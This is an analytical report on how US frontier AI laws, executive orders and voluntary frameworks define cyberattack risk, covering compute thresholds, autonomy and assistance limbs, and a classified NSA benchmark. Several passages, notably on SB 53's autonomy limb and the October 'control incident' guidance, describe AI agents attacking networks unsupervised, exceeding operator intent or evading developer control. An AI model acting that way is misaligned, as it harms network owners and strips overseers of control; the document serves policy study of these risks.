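# How frontier AI proposals outside California, New York and the EU define cyberattack risk

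## What a cyber trigger in a frontier AI rule consists of

A cyber trigger is the part of a frontier AI rule that makes a risk of cyberattack a reason for a model or its developer to fall under a duty. Frontier AI rules are the laws, executive orders and official guidance that governments write for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models, and a single one can write software, answer questions about biology or operate other computer programs. Legislators worry that such a model could contribute to mass harm, and the dangers they list usually include cyberattacks alongside biological and chemical weapons. The rules differ a good deal on when a risk of cyberattack counts.

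Most of the US state laws and House bills identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them, following California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a public database of AI laws, defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. A foundation model is also a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic). Fine-tuning and other later rounds of training count toward the total.

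That number is practical to use, though it measures the computation that went into making a model and not the model's ability to break into a computer. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition. It must consider whether developers can tell before training begins that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. A count of operations does fairly well on both.

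### Helping an attacker, attacking alone, and being attacked

Someone who attacks a network has to find a weakness in its software (a vulnerability), write code that takes advantage of it (an exploit), and then move through the network to the data or systems they want to steal or disable. A model can help with any of these steps while a person directs the work. This help lets unskilled attackers try attacks that were beyond them, and it lets skilled attackers get through more targets in the same time.

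A model may also carry out the attack itself. Developers now build AI agents by connecting models to tools and letting them pursue a task for hours. An agent might attack a network because someone told it to and left it unsupervised, or because it went beyond what its operator wanted. A US policy briefing by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes AI that can find unknown vulnerabilities, write working exploits and run complex operations with very little human input. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes state AI safety bills as concerned with both harms that models could cause on their own and harms they could help people inflict.

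Both cases involve much the same technical skill but differ in who directs the attack. This difference is legally important because a drafter can cover one case and miss the other.

Many of the same texts also regulate the security of the model itself, which is a different subject. A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output, so anyone who copies the weights has, for most purposes, copied the model. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering. The model is the target of such a theft, and the thief need not use AI. The two subjects overlap because a thief with the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards, but a duty to protect the weights applies whether or not the model is good at hacking.

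The word "cybersecurity" in a frontier AI text is poor evidence that the text has a cyber trigger, because it can also refer to network defence. The US executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register), has a long section on protecting government systems before it addresses which models are dangerous.

### California's definition and its copies

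Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. The law's cyber trigger is part of its definition of "catastrophic risk".

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage and losses. In that incident, the model must do at least one of three things: give expert-level help to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision in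 a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm involving a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

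The clause on weapons is the assistance limb of this definition, and the clause on unsupervised conduct is the autonomy limb. Cyberattack appears only in the autonomy limb, so the definition does not cover an attack that a criminal plans and writes with a frontier model and supervises throughout, however large the damage. The legislature's findings at the start of the act are broader than this operative definition. They list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the catastrophic risks that could come from malicious use as well as from malfunction.

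Other US drafters have adopted California's wording with small changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* finds the definition in Illinois's SB 315 virtually identical to California's. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, keeps the structure but adds a "cyber weapon" to the clause on assistance.

### Six matters a drafter has to settle

A cyber trigger has to specify what counts as a cyberattack, who must be acting, how much harm is required, what is excluded, who decides, and what duty follows. Many drafters start from California's answers, so this section goes through them one by one.

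SB 53 does not define "cyberattack". The autonomy limb lists the term alongside crimes that courts have long interpreted, but does not tie it to any offence. It could cover probing a stranger's server for weaknesses, copying a customer database or shutting down a power grid. In practice, the harm threshold excludes most incidents, because few of any kind cost a billion dollars.

Whether an attack falls under the autonomy limb depends on the word "meaningful", which the statute also leaves undefined. An attack clearly qualifies if an agent carries it out without its operator's knowledge, and clearly does not if the operator approves each step. A court could go either way if the operator gives one instruction, leaves the agent to run overnight and reads the results in the morning.

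The harm threshold depends on more than its two headline numbers. The damage must arise from a single incident, so a hundred separate attacks costing $20 million each would total $2 billion without meeting the threshold, unless somebody treats the whole campaign as one incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two House members released in June 2026, omitted the single-incident wording. The U.S. House of Representatives bill that followed in July includes it. The threshold also depends on what counts as property. SB 53 includes intangible property, which plausibly covers data and software. Victims of a large breach often lose market value too. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists an exemption for lost equity value among the amendments to SB 53, but the enacted definition of property does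 not mention one. The House bill expressly excludes lost equity value.

The exclusion for public information covers only risks from information that a model outputs. It therefore removes little from the autonomy limb, because an agent that breaks into a hospital network has done more than output information. The exclusion would matter much more in a rule about helping human attackers, since so much about hacking is already public.

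Under SB 53, the developer is the first to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write and publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, the thresholds it uses to make that judgment. The state does not set those thresholds. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt, so a developer can honestly underestimate a model's hacking ability without breaking the rule. The Future of Privacy Forum puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

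SB 53 mostly requires developers to assess and disclose risks, and it gives the state no power to block a release. Large developers must comply with their own frameworks, publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.

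SB 53 uses computation and revenue, not cyber risk, to determine which developers it covers. Its definition of catastrophic risk then determines what a covered developer has to look for and report. A rule can instead cover a model because of a cyber finding. The Department of Technology's yearly review of SB 53 includes only the coverage terms, not the definition of "catastrophic risk", so the computing threshold can change while the cyber language stays the same.

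### Capability-based and outcome-based triggers

A capability-based trigger depends on what a model can do, whether or not harm has occurred. An outcome-based trigger refers to an amount of harm, such as deaths or property loss, that a model might help cause.

- **Capability-based:** the director of the National Security Agency finds that a model exceeds a classified threshold of cyber capability. Under the order of June 2026 it is then a "covered frontier model", even if nobody has attacked anything with it.
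- **Outcome-based:** a developer can foresee a material risk that its model, acting unsupervised, will carry out a cyberattack costing more than $1 billion. Under SB 53 that is a catastrophic risk, which a large developer's framework must address.

Capability-based and outcome-based triggers can both apply before a disaster happens. SB 53, for example, covers foreseeable risk, and its main duties apply before release. For a capability-based trigger, an examiner can give the model a set of hacking tasks and count the successes. An outcome-based trigger also requires someone to estimate who would use the model or lose control of it, what defences the target would have, and what the damage would cost, a figure that no test produces directly.

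The extra work of applying an outcome threshold may be justified because test scores are only loosely related to harm. A model that does well against a practice network may fail against a well-defended bank, and the skill an attacker uses to find a vulnerability also helps an engineer find and repair it. A score that is alarming one year may also be commonplace the next, whereas a billion dollars of damage stays serious. However, an outcome threshold gives a developer plenty of room to conclude that a very capable model falls below it.

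California's drafters moved SB 53 from a capability-based definition of risk toward an outcome-based one. According to the State Assembly analysis, amendments merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk" and narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm. Developers must still set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, so they apply the outcome-based definition largely by testing capabilities, though the law's text specifies only the outcome.

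### Where the texts stand in December 2026

The Illinois legislature had only just sent SB 315 to the governor, on June 26, 2026, when Davis Wright Tremaine reported it as enacted. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by September the office of Representative Lori Trahan was counting Illinois with California and New York as states with frontier safety laws. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee when it was introduced on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). On December 1, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relayed a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress sits in January.

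The June order remains in effect with its original wording. A September order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that agencies need not alter earlier presidential actions. On the same day, six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says its controls include monitoring models for cybersecurity risks and preventing them from hacking.

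| Text | Date | Issuer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (the template) | Signed September 29, 2025 | California legislature | Law, in effect since January 1, 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | October 30, 2023 | President Biden | Revoked January 20, 2025 |
| Executive Order 14409 | June 2, 2026 | President Trump | Order in force; developers' participation is voluntary |
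| Illinois SB 315 | Sent to governor June 26, 2026 | Illinois legislature | Law, taking effect January 1, 2027; audit and framework duties from 2028 |
| Great American AI Act | June 4, 2026 | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan | Discussion draft, since split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | July 23, 2026 | Representatives Obernolte, Trahan and four others | Bill, pending in House committee |
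| Senate bills on catastrophic AI risk | Various | Individual senators | Bills, none enacted |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 29, 2026 | President Trump and six AI companies | Voluntary commitments |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024; version 2.0 September 2025 | TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee | Voluntary guidance |
| UK plans for frontier AI | No statutory text | UK government | No frontier AI statute; the AI Security Institute tests models |

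## Offensive cyber capability in Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, almost two years before California enacted SB 53. For legal authority, he relied mainly on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies for national defence. The order required developers to report to the government on AI models it called "dual-use foundation models". Hacking was one of the capabilities that could qualify a model as dual-use.

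### The conditions in section 3(k)

Section 3(k) of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a "dual-use foundation model". Most of its conditions describe a general type of model. The model must be trained on broad data, which excludes a program trained only on malware samples. It "generally uses self-supervision", meaning it learns by predicting missing pieces of its data, such as the next word, without people labelling each example. It must be applicable in a wide range of contexts, so a dedicated vulnerability scanner would not qualify. It must also have at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights, so a model with seven billion would fall outside the definition even if it were highly capable of cyberattacks.

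The remaining condition is that the model must show, or "could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order introduces three examples with "such as": making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyber operations; and evading human control through deception. Because these are examples, a model could meet the condition through hacking ability that doesn't exactly fit the cyber example.

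Section 3(k) set a capability-based trigger with no harm threshold, so a model could meet it as soon as its developer finished training it. A model with the capability still counted even if technical safeguards made it refuse every request for help with hacking.

### The cyber clause, word by word

The cyber example concerns a model "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations". These operations must work by "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation", and there must be "a wide range of potential targets" for them. The order defines none of these terms, so the interpretation below relies on their ordinary meanings.

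"Enabling" covers both a model that attacks by itself and one that a human attacker directs at every step. California's later definition leaves out the second case.

"Powerful" describes the operation, not the model. It presumably excludes trivial intrusions, but the order gives no scale. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a later draft guide from the Commerce Department's U.S. AI Safety Institute, gives some idea of what a scale might look like. It contrasts common website flaws, such as those that let an attacker insert database commands through a web form, with flaws in hardened software such as operating systems and firewalls. If a model could exploit only the easy flaws, but on a hundred thousand websites in a night, each intrusion would be weak, and the clause leaves open whether the whole campaign would be powerful.

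On a strict reading, the "and" in "discovery and exploitation" requires both skills, so the definition would not cover a model that could find flaws but not write working exploits. It also would not cover a model skilled only at phishing, which means tricking people into giving up passwords. "Automated" suggests that the model does most of the technical work, though a person may still choose the target.

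The phrase about a wide range of targets requires breadth, so a model that could break into only one brand of router would not meet the definition. One good test score would not establish that breadth, because, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute points out, skill at finding memory-management flaws is weak evidence of skill at finding design flaws in login systems. The word "potential" means that the definition can apply before any attack has happened.

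The phrase "could be easily modified to exhibit" is the most demanding part of the definition because it covers abilities that the model does not show in the form its developer releases. Fine-tuning to remove a model's refusals is a clear example of such a modification. It is less clear whether the phrase covers connecting the model to a debugger, a web browser and software for working through long tasks, which leaves the weights unchanged. The order defines an "AI model" as one component of an information system and defines an "AI system" separately, so a developer could argue that these additions modify the system and not the model. The argument would matter in practice because the Institute reports that such additions can significantly raise performance on cyber tasks. The order also sets no budget or skill level for "easily".

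### Computing power as an interim stand-in

In 2023, a developer could not have applied that clause confidently, especially before training a model. Biden therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to define and regularly update "technical conditions" for which models the reporting duty covered. Until the Secretary did so, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that SB 53 later adopted.

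The order set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than the general threshold of 10^26. It set no lower threshold for models trained mainly on code or records of intrusions, so a specialised hacking model was subject to the same threshold as a general chatbot.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. The interim test covered clusters with fast links between machines in one data centre and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days, though real training runs fall short of the theoretical maximum.

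The interim threshold replaced an unmeasured ability with a number that a company could find in its own records. As a result, the cyber clause did not determine who had to report. A developer had to report a model trained with more than 10^26 operations even if it was useless for hacking, but did not have to report one trained with fewer, even if it was very good at hacking.

Developers had to report their training activities and how they protected them from sophisticated attackers, who owned and held the model's weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers act as adversaries to find out what a model can be made to do. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until then, companies had to report the results of any red-team testing they had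 done on a short list of dangers, including the discovery of software vulnerabilities and the development of exploits for them. This did not require companies to run tests, so a company that had never checked whether its model could write exploits had nothing to report about that ability. The reporting provisions also gave Commerce no power to hold back a release.

### The duty on cloud providers

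Section 4.2(c) of the order contained another cyber trigger, this one for US cloud providers. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations requiring them to report any foreign customer who rented their machines to build a large model with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". He tied the provision to a national emergency over malicious cyber activity that dated from 2015.

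This wording is much looser than section 3(k). It does not require power, breadth or high performance, and almost any large language model could probably be used somewhere in a cyberattack. However, the interim test was slightly narrower than the one for developers. The model had to need more than 10^26 operations and also be trained on a cluster of the size described above, inside a single data centre. A model that a foreign customer trained across several sites might not have met the test.

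The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule in January 2024, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The bureau explained that foreign hackers rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move on to others. It feared that they would also rent such servers to train models that could assist or automate their attacks. The rule would require cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and to report a covered training deal within 15 days.

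*BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists vulnerability discovery, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a target with traffic until it fails) and generating misinformation among the uses that would bring a model under the proposed rule. The firm warned that without narrow technical limits, the definition could cover every sufficiently large model. The Bureau asked for comments on this issue, and Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024) counted 522 submissions on the rule as a whole. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy, still listed the rule as proposed and not enacted.

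### The 2024 reporting rule

The Bureau had already used the Defense Production Act to send a mandatory survey to developers on January 26, 2024. In September it proposed a rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would require a company to email the Bureau every quarter if it was conducting, or planned to conduct within six months, a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The Bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them.

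The proposal repeats the definition of a dual-use foundation model, including its cyber clause, but the duty to notify depends on computation alone. The cyber clause becomes relevant in the later questions about red-team results and safety measures. The Bureau wanted those results, including results on vulnerability discovery and exploit development, partly to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who might use such models. It also wanted to know, for commercial and military reasons, which American models were reliable enough to build into weapons and security software.

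Biden's interim threshold was based on all the computation used to train a model, whereas the proposed rule's was based on the size of a training run. Under the proposed rule, someone who fine-tuned a finished model for hacking, using far fewer than 10^26 operations, would probably have had nothing to report. SB 53 closes this gap by including later rounds of training in the total.

The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters at the time. It also acknowledged that 10^26 was above "all or virtually all models in use", so the model threshold would mainly apply to the next generation of models.

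### NIST's draft guidance on misuse

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST later renamed CAISI, wrote the draft guide mentioned above, NIST AI 800-1. The first draft appeared in July 2024 and the second in January 2025. The guide is voluntary and cites the passage of the order that called for guidance on red-team testing.

Its appendix on cyber misuse explains how a model's skill could turn into harm, which section 3(k) does not. A model may save attackers time (automation), make each attack more likely to succeed (attainment), or let more people attempt attacks (accessibility). In the U.S. AI Safety Institute's example of automation, a model takes over a task that fills 20 percent of an attacker's working time. Each operation then takes 0.8 times as long, so the attacker can carry out 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If harm rises in proportion to the number of attacks, the added risk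 from the model is a quarter of the harm that kind of attack already does to society.

The Institute does not expect this simple estimate to hold exactly. The figure may be lower if each extra target is harder to break into than the last, or higher if cheap attacks draw in new criminals. For rare disasters, it suggests multiplying the likely damage by the increase in probability that the model causes. Both methods measure what a model adds to existing danger, whereas the order's test was only whether performance was high. A model that merely matched free hacking tools could therefore count as dangerous under the order while adding almost no risk as the Institute measures it.

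### The revocation and what outlasted it

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 rescinded presidential actions. The document's opening statement of purpose discusses diversity programmes, the border and climate policy but not AI, so the revocation contains no argument against the order's cyber definition.

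Revoking the order did not immediately cancel everything that agencies had done under it. Trump told two of his policy directors to review those actions and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate. That March, he informed the House of Representatives that the emergency over malicious cyber activity remained in effect. The identity checks in the cloud proposal also kept their basis, because his list of revoked orders omitted the 2021 order behind them, which he had signed at the end of his first term. The duty to report foreign training runs lost its specific basis.

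Work on the NIST draft continued for a time after the order was revoked. *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025), a submission from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, is dated March 14, almost two months after the revocation. A March 2026 update to the company BABL AI's blog post *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) describes the draft as still active in August 2025.

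Several parts of the order reappear in later texts, most clearly the figure of 10^26. SB 53 also keeps the order's three dangers, but it ties them to a harm threshold and moves cyberattack into the part about autonomy. In June 2026, a new federal order again covered models because they can hack, using a classified benchmark instead of a verbal description. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in the newer order resemble those in Biden's. It describes the newer scheme as voluntary oversight, so Biden's compulsory reports did not return.

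### Does computing power track the ability to hack?

The argument for using computing power is mostly practical, since a developer can estimate the figure before any model exists to test. A cloud provider is even less able to judge hacking ability, because it may never see the finished model, but it knows how much computing power it has rented out. Computing power is also somewhat connected to capability, because using more of it often produces a better model. Covering too many models imposes little burden when the only duty is to report. The Bureau estimated the total burden of its 2024 rule at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if the rule covered fifteen wealthy companies.

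The objection to a compute threshold is that the connection between compute and capability is too loose for a legal definition. In January 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which tests models for the government, wrote that computation, data and parameter counts have "limited precision and an uncertain relationship to a model's capabilities". The institute was writing about misuse in general and did not measure how many capable hacking models fall below 10^26 operations, and the size of the problem remains uncertain.

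The Institute's appendix shows why a mismatch between training compute and capability is likely in cyber. A model can score higher on hacking tasks without more training if it is given better tools and prompts, more time to reason, or many attempts from which the successful one is kept. A count of training operations does not capture these gains, so the same model, with the same count, can perform poorly on hacking tasks in one set-up and well in another.

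Letting a dangerous model below the threshold go unreported is worse than requiring some paperwork from the developer of a harmless model above it. Biden's order set a lower threshold for specialised biology models and could have done something similar for cyber. Using computing power to choose which developers must test their models seems defensible, provided that the rules actually require testing. The order's interim rules selected companies by computing power but required them only to share the results of any hacking tests, not to run the tests.

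## A classified threshold: the US executive order of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told security agencies to measure a model's hacking ability with a secret test and to set a secret threshold. A model that reaches the threshold is a "covered frontier model". Biden's order had described hacking ability in words instead.

### From benchmark to designation

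Section 3 of the order gave three officials 60 days, until August 1, to set up the scheme: the Secretary of the Treasury, the Secretary of War acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, while CISA defends its civilian ones. According to the text in the Federal Register, the officials had to build a "classified benchmarking process" for assessing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. The officials also had to determine the score, or other threshold, at which a model becomes covered.

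The order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities", and it drops the word "offensive", which Biden's order had used, so a model that excels at finding security flaws so that system owners can fix them might count. The order also sets no minimum for computing power, parameters or breadth of use, although the word "frontier" suggests a large general-purpose model. As published, it could cover a small program trained only for hacking, which Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model would have excluded. The classified documents may add such conditions.

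The NSA's director has the final say, after consulting the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cyber policy) and other officials. The order assigns "such a determination" to the director right after a clause about determining the threshold, so this power could cover only the choice of threshold. Commentators generally take it to include decisions about individual models. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, writes that the director makes the final call on whether a model crosses the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the director as both setting the threshold and judging models against it.

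Developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building meets the threshold. Agencies share their assessments "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see the assessment of its own model. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify.

### Thirty days before the trusted partners

The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The order does not define these partners, but the government helps the developer choose them. Their early access is meant to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

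The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be long before its public release, although news reports often describe the period as a review before public release. A model could spend four weeks with the NSA and then three months with a few banks and utilities without anyone exceeding the limit. The order gives no grounds on which the government could object to a release and no procedure for settling a disagreement. The House Republican Policy Committee describes the purpose as an "early look" at powerful models.

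An earlier draft of the order asked for 90 days. An even earlier draft would have made the review compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that Trump had planned to sign on May 21 and that the White House had already invited leading AI executives. He postponed the signing because he did not want to impede America's lead over China, according to Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*. A shorter review fits that concern because a competitor can release a new model in three months.

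### Mythos and the choice of cyber alone

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. The company restricted access to organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme meant to help them secure important software before attackers had similar tools. Tom's Hardware treats the order as a response to Mythos and other powerful models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says Mythos triggered it. The order does not name the model, but its trusted-partner stage closely resembles Project Glasswing, except that the government helps pick the members.

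US intelligence agencies also tried Mythos on highly secure government systems, where it found flaws within hours. An official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*).

Mythos helps explain why the definition covers hacking, but less so why it leaves out other risks, such as the biological and chemical weapons that Biden's order listed alongside cyber operations. The reason is probably partly political, because a narrow national security measure was easier to reconcile with Trump's opposition to general AI regulation. A few weeks' warning can also do a lot of good in cybersecurity. A software company with early access to a strong model can find and patch its own flaws, whereas there is no quick patch for a model that helps someone make a nerve agent. Section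 2 of the order follows this defensive logic by directing CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

The narrow definition leaves out a model that is very good at chemistry but poor at hacking. The government may also find it hard to set a threshold that covers only Anthropic's Mythos models. In June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the administration that these models were "quite good" at finding and weaponising flaws but "not uniquely good". If they were right, a threshold low enough to cover Mythos would cover other models too.

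### How voluntary the scheme is

Under section 3(c), "this section" may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. This restriction applies only to section 3, so it does not take away powers the government has under other laws.

The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that the administration directed Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers to comply, and said the government's security concern did not justify the step. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, cites a July 8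 Axios report that the administration had since cleared a broad launch.

The think tank concludes that the scheme is effectively a licensing system, because any developer thinking of declining a request now knows what happened to Anthropic, though it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The concern extends beyond Trump's usual opponents. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration.

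These events show that a White House request could delay a release in the summer of 2026. They are weaker evidence about the designation itself, because Commerce relied on export controls and the benchmark was not due until August. "De facto licensing" fairly describes how the government treated GPT-5.6, but officials have not published the terms that determine whether it also describes the framework.

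### Prosecuting people who attack with AI

Section 4 deals with attackers and requires no benchmark. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into or damage a computer, or to commit another crime during the break-in. It cites three existing federal statutes, on identity fraud, unauthorised computer access and wire fraud. An executive order cannot create a new offence, and section 4 only affects how prosecutors spend their time.

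Section 4 would cover someone who used a weak, free model to break into a school's records, even though that model would fall far below the NSA's threshold. It covers attacks that a person directs from start to finish, which SB 53's autonomy provision leaves out. It also mentions people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully. An agent that broke into a network without instructions would be harder to bring under section 4, because the main federal hacking offences require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally.

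### The August framework and the lawsuit over it

An official announced on August 3 that the voluntary framework was finished, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House invited Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to discuss it the next day. Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026) says the framework covers voluntary tests of models' hacking capabilities. The White House did not disclose the metrics, how agencies would report results, or whether it would publish anything. OpenAI asked the administration to give the Commerce Department's AI specialists the central role in the testing. According to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026), the NSA also has a key role, but its deputy director would not name the participating companies.

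The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles the public to federal records unless an exemption applies. It also asked who was taking part, what legal authority the government relied on, and what terms applied to GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It sued on September 1. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the records would lose their value within weeks, because new models were already going through the review and Congress would soon decide whether to renew legal protections that GOLD EAGLE needed.

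The two sides agreed in September on a narrower request. On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it was withholding everything: 30 records, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index that came with the refusal:

- The framework is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, 2026.
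- A seven-page draft executive order dated May 24 is the only record that the government identified as covering its legal authority.
- The other 28 records, mostly emails to AI companies, name trusted partners whom the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. They run from June 25 to September 17.

The first of these emails was sent five weeks before the framework was finished and one day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6. Officials were apparently treating at least one model as covered before the benchmark was due. They may already have had a working threshold, or used the term loosely. As of December 2026, no agency appears to have publicly named a covered frontier model.

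The government is withholding the framework mainly on national security grounds. That exemption covers only properly classified information, and TecnoAndroid's article on the lawsuit, *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*, had reported that the benchmark was classified but the framework was not. A spokesperson had defended keeping the framework private anyway, saying that unclassified material need not go to everyone. Officials may have classified the framework since then, or parts of it may always have been secret. The government also cited a cybersecurity law and an exemption for privileged records. That exemption includes a privilege for deliberation before a decision, which is hard to apply to a framework that officials had called final, though the separate privilege for presidential communications might still apply. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these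 claims by early November.

It is also unclear which kinds of model the framework covers. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen 2026, Protect Democracy) describes it as applying to models whose developers do not release their code. The executive order makes no such distinction. If that description is right, a model that anyone can download would be exempt from the review, regardless of its hacking ability.

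### The September accord and later changes

The White House accord of September 29 adds commitments about how companies control their own models. On December 3, officials met the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) to set dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for ensuring that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". By January 31, 2027, minimum standards for these internal controls are due, and each company aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

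The accord is about a model's conduct, unlike the June order, which is about its ability. A strong hacking model that never leaves its test environment would satisfy the accord's commitment on unexpected access but could still be covered by the order. None of the December milestones refers to the NSA's benchmark or requires a company to submit a model for it.

NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance on the same problem on October 16. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies or safeguards. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system, a control incident originates from the AI system. If an outsider tricks the agent into an attack, the agencies count the action as instructed,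 so it is not by itself a control incident. This federal definition is close to SB 53's autonomy limb but has no harm threshold.

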